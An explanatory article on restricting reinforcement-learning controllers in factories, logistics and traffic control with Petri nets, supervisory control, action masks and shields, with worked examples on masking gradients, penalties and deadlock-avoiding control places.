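# Using Petri nets and other formal models to restrict learned controllers in factories, logistics and process plants

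## What is a learned controller, and how can a formal model restrict it?

A learned controller is a control policy that a computer acquires through training, rather than a set of rules that an engineer writes by hand. It is usually a neural network, and it is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for their results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers have trained such controllers to schedule machines, dispatch automated guided vehicles (AGVs, the driverless carriers that move goods inside a plant) and switch traffic lights. Training alone does not ensure that a controller follows the plant's rules. Engineers can enforce those rules with a formal model, a mathematical description of the plant precise enough for a program to work out which actions to rule out in each situation. Petri nets are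 one widely used kind. The controller chooses only among the actions that the model allows.

### Which job should start next?

Suppose a machine has just fallen free and three jobs are waiting for it. The *state* is everything that bears on the decision: which jobs are waiting, how long each will take, whether the machine is free. The *actions* are to start one of the jobs or to wait. After each action the plant moves to a new state and the program receives a *reward*, perhaps minus one for every minute before the last job is done, so that a high total goes with a short makespan (the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last). A *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return

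G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor, and the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s takes the plant to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the plant got there. Whoever writes the model therefore has to include in the state any history that affects what happens next. For example, the state has to include how long a job has been running, because otherwise two situations with different futures would look the same.

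At the start of training the policy is close to random. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a plain reinforcement learner as one that explores at random and repeats undesired actions several times while learning to get a high reward. In a workshop, such a learner proposes, for example, to start a job on a machine that is already cutting, or to drill a part that has not been milled yet. On a real machine these actions can cause damage. In simulation they waste only training time, but a lot of it. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) points out that only a small subset of the actions in a job shop is valid at any moment, so the learner wastes samples on impossible ones.

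Subtracting reward for each forbidden action makes such actions rarer but does not rule them out. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a trained agent that sticks to the best actions it knows is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones. The paper compares penalties with restricting the agent to safe actions, using a toy delivery task in which a simulated drone had to cross a grid while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The agent trained only with penalties kept violating the safety rule for much of its training before it learnt to avoid collisions. The agent restricted to safe actions never collided and learnt the task in a fraction of the time. The test favoured the restricted agent, because its safe actions were derived from a model in which the second drone actively tried to collide, which covered anything the simulated one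 might do.

### One machine as a Petri net

A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. The *marking*, the number of tokens in each place, is the model's current state. Four places are enough to model a single machine: "part waiting", "machine idle", "machine working" and "part done". The transition "start" needs a token in "part waiting" and one in "machine idle"; it removes both and adds one to "machine working". The transition "finish" removes that token and adds one each to "machine idle" and "part done".

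He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. Pre(p,t) is the number of tokens that transition t takes from place p, and Post(p,t) is the number it puts there. The difference, C = Post − Pre, is a table with one row per place and one column per transition:

| Place | start | finish |
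|---|---|---|
| part waiting | −1 | 0 |
| machine idle | −1 | +1 |
| machine working | +1 | −1 |
| part done | 0 | +1 |

A transition is *enabled* at a marking M when every one of its input places holds at least Pre(p,t) tokens. An enabled transition may fire, and the new marking is then

M′ = M + C(·,t)

where C(·,t) is the column that belongs to t. With two parts waiting and an idle machine, the marking is (2, 1, 0, 0), in the order of the table. Firing "start" gives (2, 1, 0, 0) + (−1, −1, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 1, 0). A part is still waiting, but "machine idle" is now empty, so "start" is no longer enabled. Firing "finish" gives (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, −1, 1) = (1, 1, 0, 1), and "start" is enabled again. One more round leads to (0, 1, 0, 2), where nothing can fire because the work is done.

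We can also use the table to prove a property of every marking without listing them all. In each column, the entries for "machine idle" and "machine working" add up to zero, so the two places together always hold exactly one token, and the machine in this model can never hold two parts. Avoiding the list matters in larger plants. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) calculate in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that ten machines with five states each give 5¹⁰ combined states, about ten million, whereas He and colleagues note that the net grows only in proportion to the number of components. Any method that has to visit every marking must still work through all the combined states.

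Nearly all the industrial work uses two extensions of the basic Petri net. Coloured tokens carry attributes, such as the type of a job or the machine it needs next, so one net can serve many kinds of job. Timed transitions have delays, so "finish" can fire only after the token has spent the machining time in "machine working".

### What the controller cannot prevent

"Start" and "finish" look alike in the net, but the controller can decide only whether machining starts, not when it ends. Ramadge and Wonham base their theory on this difference in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). *Controllable* events are those that an outside agent can disable, while *uncontrollable* events, such as a machine breakdown or the loss of a data packet, are those it cannot influence. Control theorists still use this distinction, for instance in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial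 Observation* (2026).

Ramadge and Wonham's example is a machine that can be idle, working or down. To model this machine, the net above needs another place, "machine down", and two more transitions. "Break down" moves the token from "machine working" to "machine down", and "repair" moves it from there to "machine idle". A fuller net would also have to specify what happens to the half-machined part. The controller can prevent "start" from firing, but not "break down".

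A *supervisor*, in this theory, watches events as they happen and disables controllable ones so that a specification always holds. Each decision is a set of permitted events, which must include every uncontrollable event. This limits which specifications a supervisor can enforce. For example, a breakdown can follow any start, so the supervisor can guarantee that a machine never breaks down only by never letting it start.

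The general test is short. Let L be the set of event sequences that the plant can produce, E_u the uncontrollable events, and K the permitted sequences, where K also contains every beginning of each of its members. K is *controllable* if

K·E_u ∩ L ⊆ K

which means that an uncontrollable event never carries the plant from a permitted sequence to a forbidden one. When K fails the test, there is still a unique largest part of K that passes it. A supervisor that enforces this part is *maximally permissive*: it blocks nothing beyond what the specification requires. For the machine that must never break down, the largest part contains only the empty sequence, in which nothing happens at all.

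### From possible actions to safe ones

An *action mask* is a yes/no list over the controller's actions that sets the probability of every "no" action to zero through a small change to the neural network's outputs. The simplest way to fill in the list is to copy it from the Petri net. At marking (2, 1, 0, 0) the entry for "start" is "yes", and at (1, 0, 1, 0) it is "no". In *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics*, Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues (2026) derive masks for machines, AGVs and shared tools from the conditions attached to the transitions of a coloured timed net. The result is a *feasibility mask*, which removes only the actions that the model cannot execute in the current state.

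A Petri net can rule out actions that are physically possible but unsafe. *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig, 2024) describes a controller trained to run the traffic lights at a four-way junction. An unrestricted learner could have given green to two conflicting streams of cars at once. The physical signals would allow this, but the modellers ruled it out by including a place called "Safe", which lets only one pair of lanes be green at a time. This place does the same job as "machine idle" above.

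A feasibility mask does not account for the later consequences of an action. A *safety mask* also removes actions after which avoiding a forbidden state can no longer be guaranteed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. At 95 litres, opening the valve causes no immediate problem, but up to 6 litres may flow in and none may flow out before the valve can be closed again. The mask therefore has to remove the action "open" at any level above 93 litres.

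A program finds the safe actions by working backwards from the forbidden states. It adds to this set every state from which, whatever the controller does, the plant has some possible move into the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The safe actions are those that keep the plant outside the final set whatever the plant does next. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the computation time grows linearly with the size of the model, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of machines.

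*Shield* is a broader term for any component that uses a model and a specification to block or replace a controller's unsafe actions. A safety mask is a shield that acts before the controller chooses an action. Other shields act after the controller has chosen, replacing an unsafe action with a safe alternative or, if the distance between actions can be measured, with the nearest safe one.

### Nothing bad happens, or the work gets finished

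The rules so far have all had the form "something bad never happens". If the plant breaks such a rule, a finite record of events shows it, for example by including the moment the tank overflowed. "Every job eventually gets finished" is a different kind of requirement, called liveness. No finite record can prove that the plant has broken it, because an unfinished job might still be finished later.

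Ramadge and Wonham give an example that involves both concerns. A cat and a mouse, which they say could just as well be autonomous vehicles in a factory, move through five rooms joined by one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door except one. It must prevent the two animals from being in the same room at the same time and make sure that both can always return to where they began. The maximally permissive solution lets either animal leave first. If the cat leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse into only those rooms from which it can return.

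The second condition in the maze is an example of what Ramadge and Wonham call *nonblocking*, which means that the task can still be completed from every situation that can arise. In a deadlock, several jobs or vehicles each wait for a resource that another of them holds, so the task can no longer be completed. A mask can keep the plant out of deadlock, but it can't guarantee that the task gets finished, because a controller can obey the mask and still choose "wait" forever. Könighofer and colleagues say that blocking actions can secure a liveness requirement only under an assumption about the controller, for example that it keeps trying every permitted action now and then. Without such an assumption, the shield must also force some actions, and someone has to decide when it should do so.

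### Origins

Carl Adam Petri defended his dissertation in Darmstadt in June 1962. Its English translation, *Communication with automata* (1966), starts from two physical limits, the top speed of signals and the maximum density of storage, and concludes that a computer that can grow without limit must consist of parts that act locally, without a common clock. Brauer and Reisig, in *Carl Adam Petri and "Petri Nets"*, credit the dissertation with the terms "place" and "transition", but date the first nets of today's form to a talk in 1965 and coloured tokens to the 1980s. Supervisory control developed separately. Ramadge and Wonham presented it in 1982, and Wonham and colleagues recall that the reception "ranged from indifference to hostility". One reviewer declared that finite automata had no place in control engineering, and the main paper went to three journals before it appeared in print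 in 1987. Shields began in 2015 as a safeguard for conventional reactive systems. Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2017, and the work appeared at a conference in 2018. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a shield fits the framework of supervisory control, with the learning agent as the lower-level controller whose actions the supervisor may disable.

### A guarantee about the model

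A mask's guarantee holds only until the real plant departs from the model. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their definition of a shield. They compute the shield by solving a game between the controller and the plant, and they count any plant behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. This choice is sensible because no proof could cover a plant that might do anything.

According to Krasowski and colleagues, a model used to guarantee safety may be much coarser than the plant, but it must include everything relevant to safety that the plant can do. A mask from such a model permits no actions that are unsafe in the real plant (*wrongly allowed actions*), though it may block some that are safe (*wrongly blocked actions*). Any difference between the model and the plant is a *model mismatch*, and even a small one can lead the mask to permit an unsafe action. Suppose a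 finished part jams in the machine after the software has recorded "finish". The marking has a token in "machine idle", so the mask permits "start". The equation M′ = M + C(·,t) still holds, but the machine feeds a second part into the jammed one.

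## How does a Petri net become a mask on a neural network?

Every event in the plant changes the marking, so a program has to recompute the mask before each decision. For example, a cell might have two machines, each with its own copy of the four-place net. Job A is waiting for machine 1, which is still cutting an earlier part, and job B is waiting for machine 2. The controller's three actions are "start A", "start B" and "wait".

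### One pass through the loop

1. The program reads the sensors. Machine 2 has just finished its part.
2. The program fires the matching uncontrollable transition, "finish 2", so that the marking agrees with the plant again.
3. It compares the marking with the Pre column of every controllable transition. "Start B" has the tokens it needs. "Start A" does not, because "machine 1 idle" is empty.
4. It translates the enabled transitions into the controller's actions.
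5. It writes the mask: "no" for "start A", "yes" for "start B" and "wait".
6. The neural network scores all three actions, the mask removes "start A", and the controller chooses from the other two, say "start B".
7. The program sends the command to machine 2 and fires "start B" in the net.
8. It checks that the machine has really started, and returns to the first step at the next event. If it misses an event, the marking and the plant drift apart and later masks may be wrong.

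Uncontrollable transitions such as "finish 2" are never among the actions, because no command corresponds to them. For a safety mask, the program also computes the marking that each enabled transition would lead to, and keeps the transition only if that marking is in the precomputed safe set.

Engineers have to write the translation between the net and the controller themselves. For their traffic junction, Sachweh and colleagues use one function to link each place to a state of the simulated junction and another to link each transition to an action. The neural network also receives observations that the Petri net leaves out, such as the number of cars in each lane. The Petri net can therefore stay small, since it only has to contain what determines which actions are allowed.

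Transitions do not always map one to one to actions. In a coloured net, a single "start" transition gives a separate action for every job that could use it. He and colleagues instead combine several firings into one action, which consists of a transition and the smallest set of other firings that would enable it. They compute these combinations before training, which saves time during operation.

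Some controllers have too many actions for a single list. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes agents trained for a simple strategy game in which each command has eight parts, such as which unit acts, what it does and in which direction. A 10 × 10 map allows about 92 million combinations, so the network chose each part separately. The masks covered only two of the eight parts, and the agents could still issue invalid commands. Similarly, a factory controller that picks a job and a machine separately can pair a ready job with a free machine that is wrong for it. One remedy is to choose the job first and then compute a machine mask for that job.

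### Blocking an action in a policy network

A policy network ends in one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The number of outputs is fixed, as Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) note in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, so a program can't delete an action in one state and bring it back in the next. It keeps the output and overwrites the logit:

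z′_a = z_a if the mask allows a, and z′_a = −∞ if it does not

Since exp(−∞) is zero, the blocked action gets probability zero and the softmax divides all the probability among the other actions. Suppose the network gives "start A", "start B" and "wait" the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Blocking "start A" leaves 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities become 0, 0.731 and 0.269, and "start B" is still 2.72 times as likely as "wait".

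Programmers often use a large negative number instead of −∞. Huang and Ontañón, for example, suggest −10⁸. But if the mask blocks every action, all the logits are then equal, and the softmax gives each forbidden action the same probability. With a true −∞, the program divides zero by zero, which at least makes the fault visible. The mask must therefore always leave at least one action available. In a workshop, "wait" will usually do, but a safety mask must leave an action that is safe, and waiting is not safe in every plant.

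Masking also changes what the network learns. A policy-gradient method runs the policy, records the return G that followed each action, and shifts the logits in proportion to G times the gradient of log π(a|s). The gradient with respect to each logit is one minus the action's probability for the chosen action, and minus the action's probability for every other action. If the controller chose "start B" under the mask, the gradient is (0, 0.269, −0.269), so the blocked logit does not change.

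A careless implementation might sample from the masked probabilities but compute the gradient from the original ones. That gives (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090), which after a good outcome sharply lowers the logit for "start A" in a state where the controller could not have chosen it. Huang and Ontañón proved that computing the gradient from the masked probabilities is correct for the masked policy, because in any given state the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. Agents they trained with the careless version still learned, but the policy changed much more between updates, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% with the correct gradient.

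### Blocking an action in Q-learning

Q-learning has no probabilities to mask. The network estimates Q(s,a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Let A(s) be the set of allowed actions. The masked controller chooses

a = argmax Q(s,a) over a in A(s)

and when it explores at random, it draws from A(s) as well. After each step, training moves Q(s,a) towards the target

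y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) over a′ in A(s′)

where r is the reward for that step. The restriction in the target is easy to forget. Suppose the network values a forbidden action in s′ at 50 and the best allowed one at 30, with a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9. The correct target is 26, but without the restriction it is 44. The controller never tries the forbidden action, so no experience from that state directly corrects the 50, and the error spreads to the states before it.

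*Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) describes a controller that balances work along an assembly line. The controller sets the values of infeasible actions to −∞ when it chooses an action, when it explores and when it computes the learning target. Sachweh and colleagues recompute A(s′) from the Petri net for every stored experience they use in training, so the stored record has to include the marking.

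### Replacing, projecting or punishing

Shields that act after the controller has chosen an action either *replace* a forbidden action or *project* it onto the nearest safe one. A designer can instead let the plant carry out the forbidden action and subtract a *penalty* from the reward. The table shows what each method does in the example above, where "start A" is forbidden.

| Method | start A | start B | wait |
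|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Replace with a random allowed action | 0 | 0.577 | 0.423 |
| Replace with "wait" | 0 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| Project, if "start B" counts as nearest | 0 | 0.910 | 0.090 |
| Penalise, before training has had an effect | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Only the mask preserves the relative probabilities that the network assigns to the allowed actions. The row for projection depends on an arbitrary choice of distance, because "start B" is not inherently nearer to "start A" than "wait" is. Speeds, temperatures and valve positions do have a natural distance, so projection is common for them. Masks are also harder to build for these quantities.

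Correcting an action afterwards also makes it unclear whether learning should credit the result to the action the network proposed or the one the plant carried out. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options, in which training uses the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or two records, one for each. This question does not arise with a discrete mask, because the proposed and executed actions are the same.

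In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analysed the harm that projection can do, which they named action aliasing. Suppose an AGV may drive at no more than 1 metre per second, and the controller proposes 1.5 in one run and 3 in another. Projection turns both into 1 and both earn the same reward, so the controller can't learn from the reward that 1.5 was closer to the allowed speed. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

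Krasowski and colleagues trained controllers to stabilise a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Masking, replacement and projection all prevented every violation, while the unprotected controllers still committed some after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward of the three methods, and penalising each intervention raised it further. This is weak evidence against Petri-net masks, because three of the five algorithms used continuous actions, for which the survey's mask could handle only box-shaped safe sets. For discrete actions, Krasowski and colleagues found masking particularly easy to implement and report that it performed well.

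Replacing unsafe actions can take less computation than masking them. Building a mask requires checking every action, whereas a controller with a known safe fallback has to check only the one proposed. The difference hardly matters for a feasibility mask, since each check only compares a few token counts, but it matters when one check takes a long simulation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of building design, where each action refines the design and only extensive simulation shows whether the result meets the requirements. They study agents that discover the mask by trying actions, and prove that under strong assumptions the number of mistakes has a fixed upper limit. Each mistake ends the episode in their model, which may be acceptable in a simulator but hardly on a real machine.

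### Why penalties alone work badly

Reboul and colleagues object to penalties on principle. Whether an action is permitted is fixed, so a single attempt can settle it, whereas rewards are often noisy and have to be averaged over many attempts. A penalty mixes permission into the reward, so the learner keeps incurring penalties to relearn what it could have recorded once.

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties as the number of invalid actions grew. With masks, agents that had to harvest resources earned a return of about 40 on all four map sizes. With the best penalty, −0.01 per invalid action, agents also reached 40 on the smallest map, of 4 × 4 squares, but no penalty gave a return above 1 on any larger map. A random choice picks a usable unit one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest, so the penalised agents rarely did anything useful that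 they could learn from. With a larger penalty of −1, the agents stopped making invalid moves but earned next to nothing.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a further reason. A network uses the same weights in every state, so when training pushes an action down where it is invalid, the action also becomes less likely in states that the agent has not yet reached, including those where it is needed. For an action that is valid in such a state s*, they prove the bound

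π_T(a|s*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

where n is the number of actions and K_T adds up the downward pushes that reach s* during the first T training steps. The proof assumes that the features feeding the last layer are fixed, and that those of s* overlap with those of the states already visited. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, "descend" works only on a staircase. Without a mask, its probability on staircases fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. The same could happen to a tool change that a machine needs once a shift.

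Networks trained without a mask sometimes caught up. Zabounidis and colleagues' largest unmasked network ended with a return of 43.9 in Craftax, close to the 45.6 of its masked counterpart, and it finished slightly ahead in a simpler version of the game. Much of the benefit of masking was the time it saved. Lassoued and colleagues found a larger difference in a factory simulation. With the mask, the reward of their AGV and tool-sharing controller levelled off after 200,000 steps, while without it the reward stayed unstable and never reached the same level.

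### The price of blocking too much

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mask that removes only unsafe actions need not make the controller less productive in the long run. The theorem assumes a perfect, maximally permissive filter, which replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, and treats that filter as part of the environment. If training brings the controller within ε of the best possible return in this filtered environment, the controller and filter together come within ε of the return of the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. The theorem does not cover how quickly the controller learns. In tests with a simulated car, a filter that checked each action by simulating an escape manoeuvre allowed no violations, while one based on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some.

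A mask that also blocks safe actions has no such assurance. Stappert and colleagues used masks to enforce rules of thumb as well as hard limits. In a car paint shop, where the controller had to sequence cars with few colour changes, these masks improved the results considerably. In a load-management problem that allowed only a limited number of switch-offs, the controller never learnt the task without a mask. But they warn that a mask based on a poor rule can exclude better solutions than the rule would produce.

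*Planning or Learning* (2026) reports that, for controllers maintaining several machines, raising the penalty for breakdowns did not reliably reduce them. A safety mask did reduce them, sometimes by a lot, but total costs rose sharply because the controllers carried out maintenance much more often. Neither method consistently matched the planning methods and simple rules in the same study, which avoided breakdowns altogether.

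### When the mask comes off

A mask removes the training signal that would teach a controller the rules the mask enforces. In the worked example, the gradient for the blocked action, "start A", was zero, so training in that state left its logit at 2. If someone switches off the mask, "start A" is again the most likely action, with a probability of 0.665. Training in other states can raise that probability, because the network shares its weights across states and "start A" is often the right choice when machine 1 is free.

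Zabounidis and colleagues measured this effect. In their masked networks, the internal features for states where an action was valid had a correlation of about 0.8 with those for states where it was invalid, so the features barely distinguished the two. When they removed the mask, the return in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. Also training the network to predict the mask raised the return without the true mask to 43.2, though a prediction offers no guarantee.

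Huang and Ontañón had found a milder decline. Without the mask, their agents' return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest, and they concluded that the agents could still behave usefully to some extent. The agents also chose an invalid unit between 64 and 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. The game discards such commands, but a machine might carry them out.

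The mask therefore has to stay in place for as long as the controller runs, and if the program that computes it fails, the plant should go to a safe stop. The same holds for shields that correct actions afterwards. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the corrected action, not the policy on its own. If a shield is added only after training, the controller may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the system then switches back and forth between the controller's choice and the correction, as in earlier studies cited by Oh and colleagues. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the robot's policy learns strategies that seldom trigger it.

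### An early demonstration at a traffic junction

Sachweh and colleagues built the complete control loop in 2024 for a simulated four-way junction. Each approach has one lane for cars going straight on or turning right and one for cars turning left. The network takes 16 inputs, the number of cars and the longest wait in each of the eight lanes. The lights serve the lanes in four pairs, and the controller has nine actions: turn one pair green, turn one pair red again, or do nothing.

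In the net, each pair has a "red" place and a "green" place. Turning a pair green also takes the only token from "Safe", and turning it red puts the token back. So when all the lights are red, the net allows five of the nine actions. When one pair is green, the net allows only two actions, turning that pair red or doing nothing.

The researchers trained deep Q-networks with and without the mask for 15 million steps each. They tried 256 weightings of the reward for each method, picked the two best controllers from each method, and ran each controller 200 times in simulations of up to 1,000 steps. They also ran two hand-written cycles for comparison.

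| Controller | Forbidden proposals | Average waiting time | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, first | 35.5% | 7.24 | 999.9 |
| Unmasked, second | 39.1% | 7.56 | 994.5 |
| Masked, first | 0% | 6.56 | 1,000 |
| Masked, second | 0% | 6.89 | 1,000 |
| Hand-written cycle, first | 0% | 17.2 | 133 |
| Hand-written cycle, second | 0% | 24.5 | 395 |

The first column measures forbidden proposals, but the unmasked controllers never caused two conflicting greens. A wrapper, a layer of software around the simulator, checked their proposals against the same net and replaced each forbidden one with a neutral action. Neither controller received a penalty for a forbidden proposal. If the neutral action was "do nothing", as seems likely, a forbidden proposal had the same effect as choosing to keep the lights as they were, so training did not favour one over the other. The 35% and 39%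 therefore show that a network does not learn the rules without an incentive. They don't measure how often a penalised controller would have broken them. The masked controllers score 0% by construction.

The waiting times are better evidence of the mask's value. The best masked controller kept cars waiting about 9% less than the best unmasked one, so following the net's rules during training did not lengthen waits here and may have shortened them. But the gap is small and each weighting had only one training run, so the difference could be due to chance. The large lead over the hand-written cycles is less impressive because both cycles turn every light red again after one or two steps, leaving all the lights red after 40% to 50% of their steps. The learned controllers could keep a light green for as long as cars were coming.

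The net also leaves out much that matters for safety at a real junction, including pedestrians, cyclists, amber lights and minimum green times. The token has to return to "Safe" between two greens, which forces an all-red marking, but the net has no delays, so that marking can end before the junction is clear. If a lorry is still crossing when the token returns, the mask permits the next green, and this would not count as a violation in the experiment.

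## Is it enough to allow only the actions the model can execute?

No, because a feasibility mask checks one step at a time, and a series of steps that are each executable can still end in a deadlock. This can happen in the factory that He and colleagues use as their worked example, which is small enough that we can find every deadlock by hand and see exactly what a safety mask has to add.

### Four resources, two jobs

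The factory has four resources, R1 to R4, and each holds one job at a time. Jobs on line 1 pass through R1, then either R2 or R3, then R4. Jobs on line 2 pass through R4, then R3, then R1. There are no buffers between the resources, so a job stays where it is until its next resource is free. In the Petri net, each move is a single transition. For example, when a line 1 job goes from R1 to R3, the transition takes the token from "R3 idle" and puts one back into "R1 idle".

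Suppose each line has one job. Job 1 has six positions (waiting, R1, R2, R3, R4, done) and job 2 has five, which makes 30 combinations. Three are impossible because they put both jobs in the same resource. A fourth, with job 1 in R3 and job 2 in R1, can't arise because whichever job moved last would have come from the resource the other job occupies. That leaves 26 reachable markings, the number He and colleagues report.

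In one of the 26, job 1 is in R3 and job 2 is in R4. Job 1 needs R4 next and job 2 needs R3, so neither can ever move. The factory can get there in three steps: job 1 enters R1, job 1 moves to R3, and job 2 enters R4. At each step, the transition has all the tokens it needs, so a feasibility mask allows it. After the third step, the only action left is "wait".

The missing rule is short:

(line 1 in R3) + (line 2 in R4) ≤ 1

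We can build the rule into the net as an extra place, called a control place or monitor. *A Novel Supervisory Control Algorithm to Avoid Deadlock in a Manufacturing System* (Bagheri, Aghaazizi and Doustmohammadi, 2024) gives the usual method. We write the rule as L·M ≤ b, where M is the marking and L is a row with one coefficient per place. The control place adds the row −L·C to the net's table of token changes, C, and starts with b − L·M₀ tokens, where M₀ is the initial marking. Here L has a 1 for "line 1 in R3" and for "line 2 in R4" and zeros elsewhere, and b is 1.

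| Transition | Change in the sum | Change in the control place |
|---|---|---|
| line 1 moves from R1 to R3 | +1 | −1 |
| line 1 moves from R3 to R4 | −1 | +1 |
| line 2 enters R4 | +1 | −1 |
| line 2 moves from R4 to R3 | −1 | +1 |
| every other transition | 0 | 0 |

The control place starts with one token. Since its token count plus the sum is always 1, the sum can never reach 2. The place called "Safe" at the traffic junction served the same purpose. The program that computes the mask doesn't need to change, because it still permits every enabled transition. The enabled transitions of the extended net are the safe transitions of the old one. The other 25 markings remain reachable. While job 2 is in R4, job 1 can still take the route through R2.

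### A second deadlock

With more jobs in the factory, the first control place is no longer enough. If we record only which line's job is in each resource, the factory can reach 47 patterns, and five of them contain a deadlock. Four of the five have a line 1 job in R3 and a line 2 job in R4, and differ only in whether each of R1 and R2 is empty or holds a line 1 job. The first control place rules out these four but not the fifth.

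In the fifth pattern, line 1 has jobs in R1 and R2, and line 2 has jobs in R3 and R4. The job in R1 needs R2 or R3, which are both full. The job in R2 needs R4, the job in R4 needs R3, and the job in R3 needs R1. The rule against this is

(line 1 in R1) + (line 1 in R2) + (line 2 in R3) + (line 2 in R4) ≤ 3

and its control place starts with three tokens. From each of the other 42 patterns there is still a way to finish every job, so the two control places together are maximally permissive.

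Two places could replace five here because the first rule involves only part of the state. Dideban and Alla (2009), in *Determination of Minimal Sets of Control Places for Safe Petri Nets*, use this in a method for nets in which no place ever holds more than one token. They start from the forbidden markings that the controller can enter directly from an allowed one, and look for combinations of marked places that occur in these forbidden markings but in no allowed marking. Each combination gives one rule. If every such forbidden marking contains at least one of the chosen combinations, the rules together are maximally permissive. In their example of two machines that must deliver parts in a fixed order, 7 of the 12 markings are forbidden, and the controller can enter 5 of those directly from an allowed marking. Two rules, each involving two places, rule out all five.

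### Finding deadlocks in the structure of the net

Dideban and Alla still need the complete list of reachable markings. Other researchers search the net itself for *siphons*. Clavel, Mahulea and Silva (2020), in *On Liveness Enforcement of Distributed Petri Net Systems*, define a siphon as a set of places S with

•S ⊆ S•

where •S contains the transitions that put tokens into S, and S• those that take tokens out. So every transition that could add a token to S also needs one from S. Once a siphon is empty it stays empty, and the transitions that depend on it never fire again.

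The first deadlock in the factory belongs to a siphon of four places: "R3 idle", "R4 idle", "line 1 in R4" and "line 2 in R3". Each resource is either idle or holds one job, so the number of tokens in these four places is always

2 − (line 1 in R3) − (line 2 in R4)

The siphon is empty only in the deadlock, and requiring it to keep at least one token is the same as the rule we found by hand. The second deadlock empties a siphon of seven places: the four "idle" places, "line 1 in R3", "line 1 in R4" and "line 2 in R1".

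A siphon cannot run empty if it contains a *trap*, a set of places that never loses its last token, and that trap starts with a token. Clavel and colleagues call a siphon without a trap a bad siphon, and the usual fix is to add one control place for each. This avoids listing the markings, but the number of siphons can itself grow exponentially with the size of the net. Dideban and Alla object that one well-known siphon method usually blocks more than it has to and cannot handle uncontrollable transitions.

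### Markings that are doomed but not yet stuck

In the four-resource factory the mask has to check only one step ahead, because every pattern that is not a deadlock still has a way out. Other layouts require it to check further ahead. Suppose resources A, B and C hold one job each. Line 1 runs from A through B to C, and line 2 runs from C through B to A. Job 1 is in A, job 2 is in C and B is idle. Either job can move into B. If job 1 moves, it then needs C, which job 2 occupies, while job 2 needs B. If job 2 moves, it then needs A, which job 1 occupies, while job 1 needs B. Both moves are enabled, and both end in deadlock. A mask that blocks only steps into a deadlock would block both moves, and the jobs would still be stuck. To prevent this, the mask has to stop the second job from entering in the first place.

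The backward search described earlier finds such markings if it also checks, as in supervisory control theory, that the work can still be finished:

1. Start with all reachable markings except those that the specification forbids.
2. Remove every marking from which an uncontrollable transition can lead out of the set.
3. Remove every marking from which no series of transitions inside the set leads to finished work.
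4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

The mask then permits a transition only if it leads to a marking in the remaining set. Step 2 assumes that the worst uncontrollable transition will occur. It ignores probabilities, so a breakdown that happens once in ten years removes a marking just as a daily one does. Step 3 counts the same transitions as ways to make progress, because no job gets done unless machines finish their work.

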